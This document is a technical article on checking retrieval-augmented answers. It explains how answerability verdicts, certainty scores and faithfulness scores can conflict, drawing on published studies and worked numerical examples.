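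For the IBM adapter, the developer can fix this by subtracting the score from 1 before displaying it as a risk. That doesn't work for every pair of metrics with opposite names. LatticeFlow AI, which sells evaluation tools, has a faithfulness score on which 1.0 is the best value and a hallucination rate on which 1.0 is the worst, but the hallucination rate counts only claims that are both unsupported and false. If an answer contains ten claims, of which seven are supported, two are unsupported but true, and one is unsupported and false, its faithfulness is 0.7 and its hallucination rate is 0.1, so the two numbers don't add up to 1.

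### The answerability verdict

In the IBM paper's example for the answerability adapter, a user asks about the Indian independence movement and its leader Vallabhbhai Patel, then types "how do you pronounce Vallabhbhai?". The retriever finds three passages about Patel, covering his children, his date of birth and a surveillance affair. None gives the pronunciation, so the correct verdict is "unanswerable". A check that measured only whether the passages were on topic could easily pass them.

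The team built the training data from government documents in MT-RAG, IBM's benchmark of multi-turn RAG conversations. Some conversations came from people and the rest were synthetic. In the unanswerable examples, the documents lacked the information needed to answer the final question. The language model Mixtral then checked the labels, and the team discarded examples that looked wrong.

On SQuADRun, another name for SQuAD 2.0, the adapter recognised 87.2% of answerable questions but only 68.0% of unanswerable ones, so it wrongly accepted about a third of the unanswerable questions. On MT-RAG it recognised 89.3% of unanswerable questions and 82.4% of answerable ones, so its more common mistake there was to reject an answerable question. The adapter may have missed more unanswerable questions on SQuADRun because people wrote them to resemble answerable ones. Training on documents from one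 of MT-RAG's own collections may also have helped it on that benchmark. A classifier based on the older Llama 2 7B did slightly better than the adapter on MT-RAG and clearly worse on SQuADRun.

Both sets of error rates come from testing the adapter alone, and a developer can't assume either will apply to a new product. The adapter recognised far fewer unanswerable questions when IBM tested it in a pipeline with passages from a real retriever.

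Checking answerability is much like checking entailment and requires overlapping skills. Parchiev and colleagues tested several models on answerability with SQuAD 2.0. ModernBERT, a small general-purpose model, did no better than chance even after fine-tuning, while a DeBERTa model previously trained on inference data reached an AUROC of 0.913. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge did best, at 0.957. Uncertainty scores barely indicated whether the passage contained the answer, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

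The tasks still differ in what the component has to find. An entailment check starts from a particular sentence and tests whether the passages imply it. An answerability check has no sentence to start from. It has to establish whether the passages support at least one plausible answer, whatever that answer turns out to be (researchers have a formal definition for this, called sufficient context). Roughly, for passages $P$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$:

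$$\text{faithful: } P \text{ supports } a \qquad\qquad \text{answerable: there is some } a' \text{ that answers } q \text{ and that } P \text{ supports}$$

The answer $a$ that the model later writes may differ from the $a'$ that makes the question answerable. If the manual gives the pump a three-year warranty and the model writes "five years", the question is answerable but the answer is unfaithful. Conversely, if a user asks about the motor's warranty, which the manual doesn't mention, and the model replies that the pump has a three-year warranty, the reply is faithful but the question is unanswerable.

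### Questions, answers and sentences

A pipeline that runs all three checks gets one answerability verdict per question, one certainty score per answer and one faithfulness score per sentence. In an invented example, a user asks how to descale a coffee machine, and the retriever finds the right page of the manual. The answerability verdict is "answerable", the certainty score is 85%, and the sentences of the answer get these faithfulness scores:

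| Sentence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Empty the water tank and take out the filter. | 0.9–1.0 |
| Fill the tank to the line with descaling solution. | 0.9–1.0 |
| Hold the steam button for three seconds to start. | 0.9–1.0 |
| You can use vinegar instead of the solution. | 0–0.1 |
| The cycle takes about 20 minutes. | 0.9–1.0 |
| Refill the tank with fresh water and run it again. | 0.9–1.0 |

The manual does not mention vinegar. Under IBM's rule, this one sentence makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. The certainty score and the answerability verdict still pass. The verdict is correct, since the manual explains how to descale the machine. The unsupported sentence barely affects the certainty score, because that score covers all six sentences at once.

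A simple certainty score shows how this happens. Suppose that each sentence has 20 tokens, and that the typical (geometric mean) token probability is 0.95 in the supported sentences and 0.80 in the one about vinegar. The average log probability over the whole answer is

$$\frac{100 \ln 0.95 + 20 \ln 0.80}{120} \approx -0.080,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.92 per token. The doubtful sentence has lowered the score only from 0.95 to 0.92. IBM's score is not an average of this kind, but it has a similar weakness. Its calibrator learned from answers graded by their similarity to a reference answer, and an answer with five good sentences and one bad one may well be similar enough to count as correct.

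The score would be lower if "correct" meant that every sentence was right. If the five supported sentences each had a 97% chance of being right and the sentence about vinegar had a 60% chance, the chance that all six were right would be 0.97⁵ × 0.6, or about 52%, assuming independence. A threshold of 70% would then flag the answer, in agreement with the faithfulness check. A developer could also remove the conflict by averaging the faithfulness scores, but then both checks could pass the answer. The average of the range midpoints is 0.80, which looks acceptable, so the user would still receive the advice about vinegar.

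Answerability verdicts and faithfulness scores can also conflict because they are produced at different times. The answerability verdict applies only to the passages the pipeline had when it ran the check. If the verdict is "unanswerable" but a second search succeeds, the model may write a well-supported answer from the new passages. A log that keeps the first verdict will then show "unanswerable" next to high faithfulness scores, although the two results concern different passages.

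The pipeline has to measure certainty in smaller units to find out which sentence the model is unsure of. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, note that semantic entropy gives a single figure for the whole of a long answer. They recommend splitting the answer into individual facts, having the model verify each one several times, and computing the entropy for each fact separately. With five samples per fact, the coffee-machine answer would need at least 30 extra model calls, compared with one for IBM's certainty adapter.

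## High certainty with low faithfulness

IBM's first puzzle was an answer with high certainty but low faithfulness. Both checks can be right, because certainty is about whether the answer is true and faithfulness is about whether the supplied text supports it. A person can be sure of a date and equally sure that it isn't in the book in front of them. The puzzle looks stranger than it is because Danilevsky and colleagues explain a low faithfulness score as meaning that "the model believes the answer to be mostly unfaithful", which sounds like doubt about the answer.

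It is harder to say how often an answer with these scores is true, because a confidently wrong answer can get the same scores.

### Four combinations of truth and support

Suppose the retriever finds one passage: "Kilimanjaro is a volcano in Tanzania and rises to 5,985 metres." The height is a misprint for 5,895. A model then writes four sentences, and two ideal checks score them.

| Sentence | True? | Supported? | Certainty | Faithfulness |
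|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania. | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| It is 5,985 metres high. | No | Yes | Low | High |
| It is the highest mountain in Africa. | Yes | No | High | Low |
| Edmund Hillary was the first to climb it. | No | No | Low | Low |

The checks conflict on the height and on "highest mountain in Africa" even though both are working correctly, so better detectors would not remove the conflicts.

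In practice, a model that has read "5,985 metres" may well be certain of it, in which case both checks pass a false sentence. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on calibrating stated confidence in RAG, calls a passage that supports a wrong answer "counterfactual". It distinguishes such passages from "gold" passages, which support the right answer, from passages that are on topic but insufficient, and from irrelevant ones. The label depends on the question, so the Kilimanjaro passage is gold for a question about the country, counterfactual for one about the height, and on topic but insufficient for one about the first ascent.

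### How many unsupported claims are true

Most RAG datasets label only whether the retrieved text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so they cannot show how many unsupported claims are true. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that labels both. Its 76 questions are the 44 from RAGTruth with the most hallucinated claims and 32 technical ones written by GPT-4, such as how solar power generates electricity. Four small models answered each question using three Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims that each state one fact.

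Of the 1,782 claims Llama 3B Instruct produced, 91.0% were true, 5.8% were false and 3.1% were unverifiable. The passages did not support 62.6% of the claims. Since 91.0% and 62.6% add up to 153.6%, at least 53.6% of the claims must have been both true and unsupported. If a check had flagged every unsupported claim, at least 85% of the flagged claims would have been true (53.6 out of 62.6). Few of the unsupported claims openly contradicted the passages, since contradictions made up less than 5% of the data.

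These numbers depend heavily on the prompt, which told the model to take equal numbers of claims from the passages and from its own knowledge, so a large share was bound to be unsupported. A model told to use only the documents should make far fewer unsupported claims. The topics also suited the model, because even small models are trained on a good deal of text about solar power. The training data probably included nothing about a given company's refund rules, so the model's unsupported claims about those could be much less accurate.

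The labels have errors too. GPT-4o with web search assigned them first. In a check against human labels, its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels only about 40%. People therefore rechecked the 359 claims in those two groups but not the 1,423 labeled "true". If a tenth of those 1,423 are not true, the true share drops by eight percentage points, and the minimum overlap between true and unsupported claims falls from 53.6% to about 46%, which is still large.

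### Confidence without the passages

A true claim that the passages don't support presumably comes from the model's training. To measure how well the model learned a claim, Fadeeva and colleagues remove the passages from the prompt, run the model over the answer it has already written, and multiply the probabilities of the claim's tokens. This takes one extra pass through the model, without generating a new answer.

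The score predicted support worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.273. An AUROC above 0.5 would mean that unsupported claims usually got lower confidence than supported ones, but in about 73% of pairs of one supported and one unsupported claim, the unsupported claim got the higher confidence. This makes sense because a claim copied from a passage often contains details that the model would not have produced by itself. With the passages left in the prompt, token probabilities for the same claims tended to be higher when the claim was supported, but only weakly (AUROC 0.614).

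Among unsupported claims, the same score was the best of the seven tested predictors of truth. Its AUROC for detecting false claims was 0.667, meaning that a false claim got lower confidence than a true one in about two thirds of pairs. The next best score reached 0.585. The faithfulness score was no better than chance, at 0.477.

Across all claims, however, confidence measured without the passages was barely better than random guessing at identifying false ones. For example, suppose true unsupported claims typically score 0.6, false unsupported claims 0.4 and true supported claims 0.2. The score correctly ranks true claims above false ones within the unsupported group, but in the combined list, the false claims rank above the true supported ones. Such a score is useful only once the developer knows whether the passages support the claim.

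The result also depends on answer length. On four datasets of short factual questions, confidence measured without the passages reached an AUROC of only 0.602 among answers with low faithfulness scores, while a measure of how much sampled answers differ reached 0.807.

### Combining the two scores

The method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, FRANQ, uses the faithfulness score to decide how much weight each certainty score should get. Every claim is either supported or unsupported, so the probability that it is true splits into two parts:

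$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{true and supported}) + P(\text{true and unsupported})$$

By the definition of conditional probability, each part is the probability of being in that group times the probability of being true within it:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{supported}) \times P(\text{true if supported}) + P(\text{unsupported}) \times P(\text{true if unsupported})$$

Take the sentence about the highest mountain in Africa. Suppose the detector gives it a 0.1 chance of being supported, and the two certainty scores are 0.6 if it is supported and 0.95 if it is not. Then

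$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.915.$$

For the sentence about Hillary, suppose the model's own knowledge gives only 0.3 in place of 0.95:

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.33.$$

Both sentences have the same low faithfulness score, but the first is probably true and the second probably false. The low score only means that their accuracy depends more on the model's own knowledge, and is not evidence against either one.

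The formula is exact, but its inputs are estimates. The method estimates the chance of support with AlignScore, a small model trained to compare claims with text. For long answers, both certainty scores are the claim's token probability, computed with the passages in the prompt for supported claims and without them for unsupported claims. For short answers, both scores come from sampling, and the supported case uses semantic entropy.

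### Calibrating each branch

Raw token probabilities can't go into this formula directly because long claims get low scores even when they are almost certainly true. Fadeeva and colleagues convert the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from scores to observed accuracy and requires only that the curve never decreases.

In an invented example, unsupported training claims fall into three equal groups with raw scores around 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and the shares of true claims are 82%, 95% and 93% respectively. The share falls from the second group to the third even though the raw score rises, so the method averages those two groups, and the calibrated values become 0.82, 0.94 and 0.94. A new unsupported claim with a raw score of 0.20 therefore gets 0.94.

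The main version of the method fits one calibration curve on supported claims and another on unsupported ones. Across all claims together, the score without passages hardly predicts truth, so a single curve for that score would be nearly flat and its information would be lost. Separate curves were better at finding false claims in long answers for three of the four models. For Gemma 4B, calibrating on all claims together worked better.

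Calibration cut the expected calibration error on Llama 3B's long answers from 0.44 to 0.03, but a constant score of 94% would have done about as well, because about 94% of the verifiable claims were true.

### How much the combination helps

AUROC can look good when the cases of interest are rare, so the paper's main results use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from catching a few false claims to catching all of them. Ranking the claims at random gives a PR-AUC of about the share of false claims, around 0.06 here.

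| Method, long answers | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (approximate) | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| Confidence without passages | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.112 |
| Faithfulness score alone | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.068 | 0.061 |
| Best ordinary certainty score | 0.117 | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Learned combiner, same three inputs | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.090 |
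| FRANQ, calibrated per branch | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.081 | 0.090 |

The "learned combiner" is XGBoost, a standard method that builds many small decision trees from labelled examples. With the same three inputs, it did worse than the formula on three models and tied on the fourth. Its first tree for Llama 3B still learned much the same structure as the formula. It splits on the faithfulness score, then uses confidence with the passages if that score is high and confidence without them if it is low. The formula has this structure built in, which probably helps when there are only a few hundred training claims and very few are false.

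All the numbers in the table are low. Even the best result, 0.173, means most flagged claims are true. The numbers are also noisy. If the Llama 8B test set of 500 claims has the average share of false claims, about 25 are false, and moving a few of those up or down the ranking would change the comparison.

Short answers are a more reliable test because false ones are much more common. Averaged over the four datasets, the formula's PR-AUC was 0.04 to 0.12 higher than that of the combiner with the same inputs on every model. But it beat the best ordinary certainty score by at most 0.029, and by only 0.002 for Llama 3B. A developer who already samples several answers and measures their agreement would gain little accuracy from adding a faithfulness score for this purpose.

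Converting the faithfulness score to a yes or no usually hurt performance. With a threshold of 0.5, the PR-AUC of the branch-calibrated version fell from 0.140 to 0.111 on Llama 3B's long answers and from 0.631 to 0.556 on its short ones. More than 40% of claims in long answers had faithfulness scores between 0.1 and 0.9, often because the passages partly supported them. One passage stated that most chestnuts ripen within a 10–30 day period, and the model's claim that this was the best time to harvest them scored 0.61.

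Suppose the two branches have certainty scores of 0.6 and 0.95. Without a threshold, the formula gives 0.77 for a claim with a faithfulness score of 0.51 and 0.78 for one with 0.49. With a threshold at 0.5, it gives 0.6 and 0.95. Adding the threshold improved the uncalibrated version on short answers, which was an exception. The raw scores in that version were so poorly scaled that mixing them may have done more harm than choosing one.

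### Passages with errors in them

The formula handles the Kilimanjaro misprint poorly. Because the passage supports "5,985 metres", the formula gives nearly all the weight to the model's confidence with the passage in the prompt. That confidence may come from the passage itself.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested two kinds of bad retrieval with Llama 3B on short questions. In one test, they replaced half the passages with unrelated ones, which lowered answer accuracy by 7% on average. The formula still did best, with a PR-AUC of 0.695 against 0.687 for the best ordinary score. In the other test, GPT-4o rewrote half the passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date or place. The formula and the combiner with the same inputs tied at 0.813, and confidence without the passages reached 0.801 on its own. With unrelated passages, that confidence score was among the weakest, at 0.502.

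For the passages with planted errors, though, the researchers changed the formula. In the supported branch, they used the model's confidence without the passages, because that worked best there. This is sensible if a developer knows that the passages contain errors, since the model's own knowledge is then the only independent check, but a developer usually doesn't know. The test shows that a suitable version of the formula can handle false passages, but not that a fixed version would handle both kinds of bad retrieval.

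### How passages raise certainty

Passages can raise certainty even when they don't support the answer. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a system adds passages to the prompt. Here, $r_1$ is the answer without passages and $r_2$ is the answer with them. The last column gives the average semantic entropy for Llama 2 7B on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects.

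| Axiom | Answer | Passages | Uncertainty should | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | $r_2$ same as $r_1$ | Support it | Fall | 3.78 → 3.21 |
| 2. Negatively consistent | $r_2$ same as $r_1$ | Contradict it | Rise | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| 3. Positively changed | $r_2$ differs | Support $r_2$, contradict $r_1$ | Fall | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| 4. Negatively changed | $r_2$ differs | Support $r_1$, contradict $r_2$ | Rise | 4.15 → 3.55 |
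| 5. Neutrally consistent | $r_2$ same as $r_1$ | Unrelated | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

(These values come from a version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities, so they are not on the same scale as the version that counts answers.)

The axioms assume that the passages are true and don't contradict one another on the question. Axioms 3 and 4 follow from the idea that a true answer should have lower uncertainty than a false one. The other three rest on intuition. For example, if a model answers that Manchester United play at Wembley, and gives the same answer after a passage listing their ground as Old Trafford is added to the prompt, its uncertainty should at least increase.

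The study tested seven uncertainty scores with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. The passages came from ordinary retrievers, a hand-picked relevant source or a random, irrelevant one. Axioms 1 and 3 mostly held, but uncertainty usually fell when axioms 2 and 4 required it to rise. One score based on agreement between samples rose in only 7% of the PopQA cases covered by axiom 2. No score satisfied axiom 5 in every setting, although all seven did for Mistral on PopQA.

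There were exceptions. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the model's answers rose when passages led it from a right answer to a wrong one, as axiom 4 requires. But uncertainty generally falls when the prompt includes passages, whatever they contain. Even a random document lowered Llama 2's average semantic entropy on PopQA from 4.86 to 4.37.

The Axiom 5 results make this fall in average uncertainty harder to interpret. When an irrelevant document left Llama 2's answer unchanged, uncertainty often rose. The fall must therefore come from questions where the answer changed, perhaps to one the model repeats more consistently.

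Two features of the design may also exaggerate the problem. The prompt with passages asked for at most ten tokens, while the prompt without them had no limit. Shorter answers tend to have higher probabilities and leave less room for variation, so part of the drop may come from this instruction. The main test also counted wrong answers as contradicted by the passages without comparing the two, although a retriever can easily return text that doesn't mention the matter. A second test compared them with an entailment model and gave similar results, but it merged "neutral" with "supports", which may understate the problem.

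The effect also varies between models. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models multiple-choice medical questions and concluded that unrelated documents rarely raise confidence, but Phi-3.5 is a clear exception in their results. On questions it got wrong, the average probability of its chosen option rose from 0.51 without documents to at least 0.80 with three irrelevant ones. For PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, the same average fell from 0.53 to about 0.31. Documents that are on topic but incomplete may be more dangerous than random ones, and retrievers are also more likely to return them. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) argues that partial evidence can amplify confident hallucination, and cites work from 2023 in which models expressed higher confidence when passages were present but insufficient.

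This suggests a more worrying explanation for high certainty with low faithfulness. The model may not know the answer from its training and may have guessed, with passages in the prompt making the guess look safer than it was. One way to investigate is to compute certainty with and without the passages. If it is high both times, the model's own knowledge probably produced the answer, though the answer may still be false. If it is high only with passages that don't support the answer, there is little reason to trust the answer.

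### Using support as evidence of truth

Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score $U$ by a factor depending on support:

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E + k_2 R_1 + k_3 R_2$$

$E$ measures whether the two answers agree, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well the passages support each of them. The best version uses a small fact-checking model to measure support, with weights $k_1$ to $k_4$ of 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20, so nearly all the weight is on whether the passages support the final answer.

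Suppose a model gives the same answer with and without passages. The factor is 0.20 if the passages fully support the answer ($\alpha = 1$) and 1.15 if they give no support ($\alpha = 0.05$). The unsupported answer therefore gets almost six times the uncertainty, even if the model was equally sure in both cases. A true answer such as "Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in Africa" would be penalised if the passages didn't support it.

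The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA and from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA. Support from the passages is good evidence that a claim is true when the passages are reliable and the model knows little about the subject. It was poor evidence in the long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues collected, where most unsupported claims were true and the faithfulness score alone was only slightly better than random ordering.

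The correction would also make the two checks conflict less often, but partly because the certainty score would itself start to measure faithfulness. A developer who wants to know when the model is right without help from the documents would lose that information.

### Is a true but unsupported claim a hallucination?

Researchers disagree about whether a correct statement is a hallucination when the passages don't support it. RAGTruth and the IBM library define hallucination as content without that support, so "the highest mountain in Africa" is a hallucination if the passages don't contain it. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a correct statement from outside the passages should not count as one.

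*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two definitions for answers that come with a short reference text. They agree when the answer is correct and adds nothing to the reference, when it adds a false detail, and when its main point is wrong. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. In RAG they also differ on the Kilimanjaro misprint, where the reference is wrong.

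The support definition is easier to apply because a checker needs only the answer and the passages. A test of truth needs an outside authority, and even GPT-4o with web search was wrong about most of the claims it labelled false or unverifiable. For some questions, such as what a company's refund terms are, the only authority is the company's own document. Readers of a RAG answer may also assume that everything in it comes from the documents, so an unsupported sentence can mislead them about its origin even if it is true.

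It seems odd to call a true sentence a hallucination because the retriever didn't find a passage that supports it. The same sentence would no longer count as one if tomorrow's search returned a better passage. Someone who defines hallucination as a lack of support can reply that the label should depend on retrieval, because it describes how the system produced the sentence.

Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on how much background knowledge the annotator allows, so two annotators can label the same sentence differently. The guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for descriptions of images, generally count added facts as hallucinations if the image cannot verify them. Under these guidelines, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel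 Tower is in the background. The picture doesn't show that the tower is in Paris, so the annotator has to know it. Similarly, a passage that puts Kilimanjaro in Tanzania supports "Kilimanjaro is in Africa" only for a reader who knows where Tanzania is. In the data from Fadeeva and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed about support for 78 of 100 claims and about truth for 87.

*HalluLens* (2025) defends a third definition, which compares the output with both the model's input and its training data. Under this definition, a model that names as current a president who left office after its training ended is wrong but not hallucinating. The sentence about Africa's highest mountain is not a hallucination either, as long as the training data contained the fact. The distinction is useful for studying why models make things up, but few developers can search the training data of the models they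 use.

Other authors use "hallucination" for both failures. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into "factuality" and "faithfulness" types, and so does *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), which adds that the field is still working out its categories. This broad usage is harmless in a survey but misleading in a pipeline, where a high certainty score seems to contradict an alarm labelled "hallucination". If the alarm were labelled "not found in the documents", most people would see that both results can be right.

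## Answers to questions judged unanswerable

In IBM's second puzzle, the answerability check classifies a question as unanswerable, and the model then writes an answer with many citations. In a simpler version, the model answers correctly without citations. The model may have learned the answer in training, as in the Eiffel Tower example. But models can also get such questions right in other ways, and recall from training can't explain the citations.

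### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, first posted in November 2024) formally defines answerability. A question has sufficient context in a set of passages if some answer is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that the answer could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place.

The definition does not depend on the true answer, so passages that support a wrong answer still count as sufficient. For example, the passage with the misprinted height of Kilimanjaro makes "How high is Kilimanjaro?" answerable. Joren and colleagues chose this definition because a live system has no true answer to compare with and the reference answers in benchmarks contain errors.

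The definition is strict in other ways. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not guess a missing link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish his country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about his taking the train from Paris to Marseille would establish that he lives in France. Many people would accept the first sentence about Ali as enough. Under their looser standard, fewer correctly answered questions would be labelled unanswerable.

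The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a rater to apply the definition at scale, giving it instructions and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, with four errors in each direction. An entailment model reached only 83%, even though it also received the true answer.

The rater then labelled questions from three datasets: FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, and MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which often require combining several facts. It labelled the passages insufficient for 23% of the FreshQA questions and more than half of the questions in the other two datasets. The table shows how often models answered correctly when the passages were insufficient.

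| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues report that the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions judged unanswerable. A pipeline that withheld every answer to these questions would therefore have discarded many correct ones.

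The share depends heavily on the questions, though. In the set of 115 cases, which the team chose because they depend on the passages, five models correctly answered only 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient passages. Private documents may lower the share further. Ravuri (2026) argues in *RCL* that training data often includes similar public code, which lets a model fill gaps in what the retriever finds, but never includes a company's internal functions. An "unanswerable" verdict is therefore a much stronger warning when the question is about those functions.

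### How models get these questions right

Joren and colleagues list several explanations for correct answers to questions judged unanswerable. One is memory. GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages. They believe memory explains most of the correct answers, but they report that many remain after they remove the questions a model can answer unaided.

Some of the remaining correct answers are lucky guesses. "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" has two possible answers, so a guess has about an even chance of being right, and the odds are similar for a question about which of two bands has more members. A vague question can also have several defensible readings, and the model may happen to choose the one the reference answer uses.

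In other cases, the passages contain part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. A model can supply the role if its training covered the series, although it might have failed to answer without the list.

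Answers that combine the passages with the model's own knowledge complicate the test suggested earlier, which computes certainty with and without the passages. High certainty that appears only with passages that don't support the answer is usually a bad sign, but these combined answers could show the same pattern and be correct.

In the test on 115 cases, about 8% of the rater's "insufficient" labels were wrong. If that rate held for the three datasets, rater error would add at most eight percentage points to the figures in the table, even if models answered nearly all of the mislabelled questions correctly. The error rate may be higher on questions that need many steps, such as finding how many cyclists won all three of the major women's tours in one year. For that question, the rater has to cross-reference lists of races and winners, and it may label the passages insufficient even though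 the answer can be worked out from them.

### Do passages make models abstain less?

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less once they had passages. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. All three models date from mid-2024. The paper suggests that any context at all may make a model more confident and so more likely to hallucinate.

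The drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where the passages were sufficient for 77% of questions, so a model that abstained on exactly the other 23% would have shown almost the same drop. The human-labelled cases are more informative. When the passages in those cases were insufficient, Gemini abstained on 50% of questions and answered 40% incorrectly.

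Studies of newer models disagree about the direction of the effect, partly because they use different kinds of unanswerable question. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used questions that no document could settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. When they gave a search tool to nine models, including o4-mini and Kimi-K2, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the abstention rate on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

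*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found the opposite with 27 models. Its 300 unanswerable questions are about additions to the video game *Minecraft* made after March 2025, when the document collection ends. The retriever therefore finds passages about similar items but not the one in the question. The table gives the share of these questions to which the model responded that it didn't know. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"), so the average covers 40 configurations.

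| Model | No passages | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with thinking | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| Average of 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

A single retrieval significantly raised the rate in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. Newer models were not reliably better at abstaining. The Qwen3.5 figures are low partly because those models often responded that the item in the question did not exist, which Thakur and colleagues do not count as an abstention.

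Retrieved passages can also make a model too cautious. In *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for research groups, adding five retrieved abstracts raised the abstention rate from 23% to 75% for Qwen3.6 and from 4% to 50% for Qwen3.8. Both models scored worse than without any documents. When the right abstract was missing, they treated the retrieved ones as authoritative and didn't try to answer from memory.

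The content of the passages probably matters more than their presence. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained on only 16–20% of questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when they all indicated there was none. Documents indicating that a question has no answer are rare, since people seldom write down that something is unknown.

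This could be a problem for systems that keep searching. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026), who both worked on the 2024 study, describe a Google product that searches until it has sufficient context. In the *Minecraft* experiment, allowing up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered average abstention by ten points but raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then retrieved a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Google's system works differently and may avoid this, but any such system needs a way to stop and report that it still lacks the answer.

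Passages that support a wrong answer are a harder problem, because even a perfect answerability check would judge them sufficient. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models instructed to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. The models almost always abstained when the answer was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions when one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

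### Combining the verdict with confidence

Since many answers are correct despite insufficient passages, Joren and colleagues use the sufficiency verdict together with the model's rating of its own answer. For Gemma, they sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge each one several times. This would have cost too much for the commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and used the higher probability.

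A logistic regression combines the signals. It predicts errors, but the equivalent formula for a correct answer is easier to read:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 s)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, and $s$ is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if not. The regression learns the weights $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ from answers already marked right or wrong. With invented weights of −2, 3.5 and 1, three answers would get these results:

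| Answer | Confidence | Passages | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Insufficient | 69% |
| B | 0.4 | Sufficient | 60% |
| C | 0.4 | Insufficient | 35% |

With a threshold of 50%, the system would show A and B and withhold C. A rule based only on the sufficiency verdict would withhold A, and a rule requiring confidence of at least 0.5 would withhold B.

Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right, so the researchers compared methods at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). Adding the verdict to confidence raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On HotpotQA, the gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro was more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. The gain for Gemma 2 27B on the same dataset exceeded 10%, but only at the strictest thresholds.

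For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the verdict a weight of zero, so the combined method was identical to using confidence alone. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues suggest that with so many errors, confidence already captured most of what could be predicted. The verdict did carry some information, since Gemma was right 23% of the time with sufficient passages and 10% without, but it added nothing to the confidence score in the regression.

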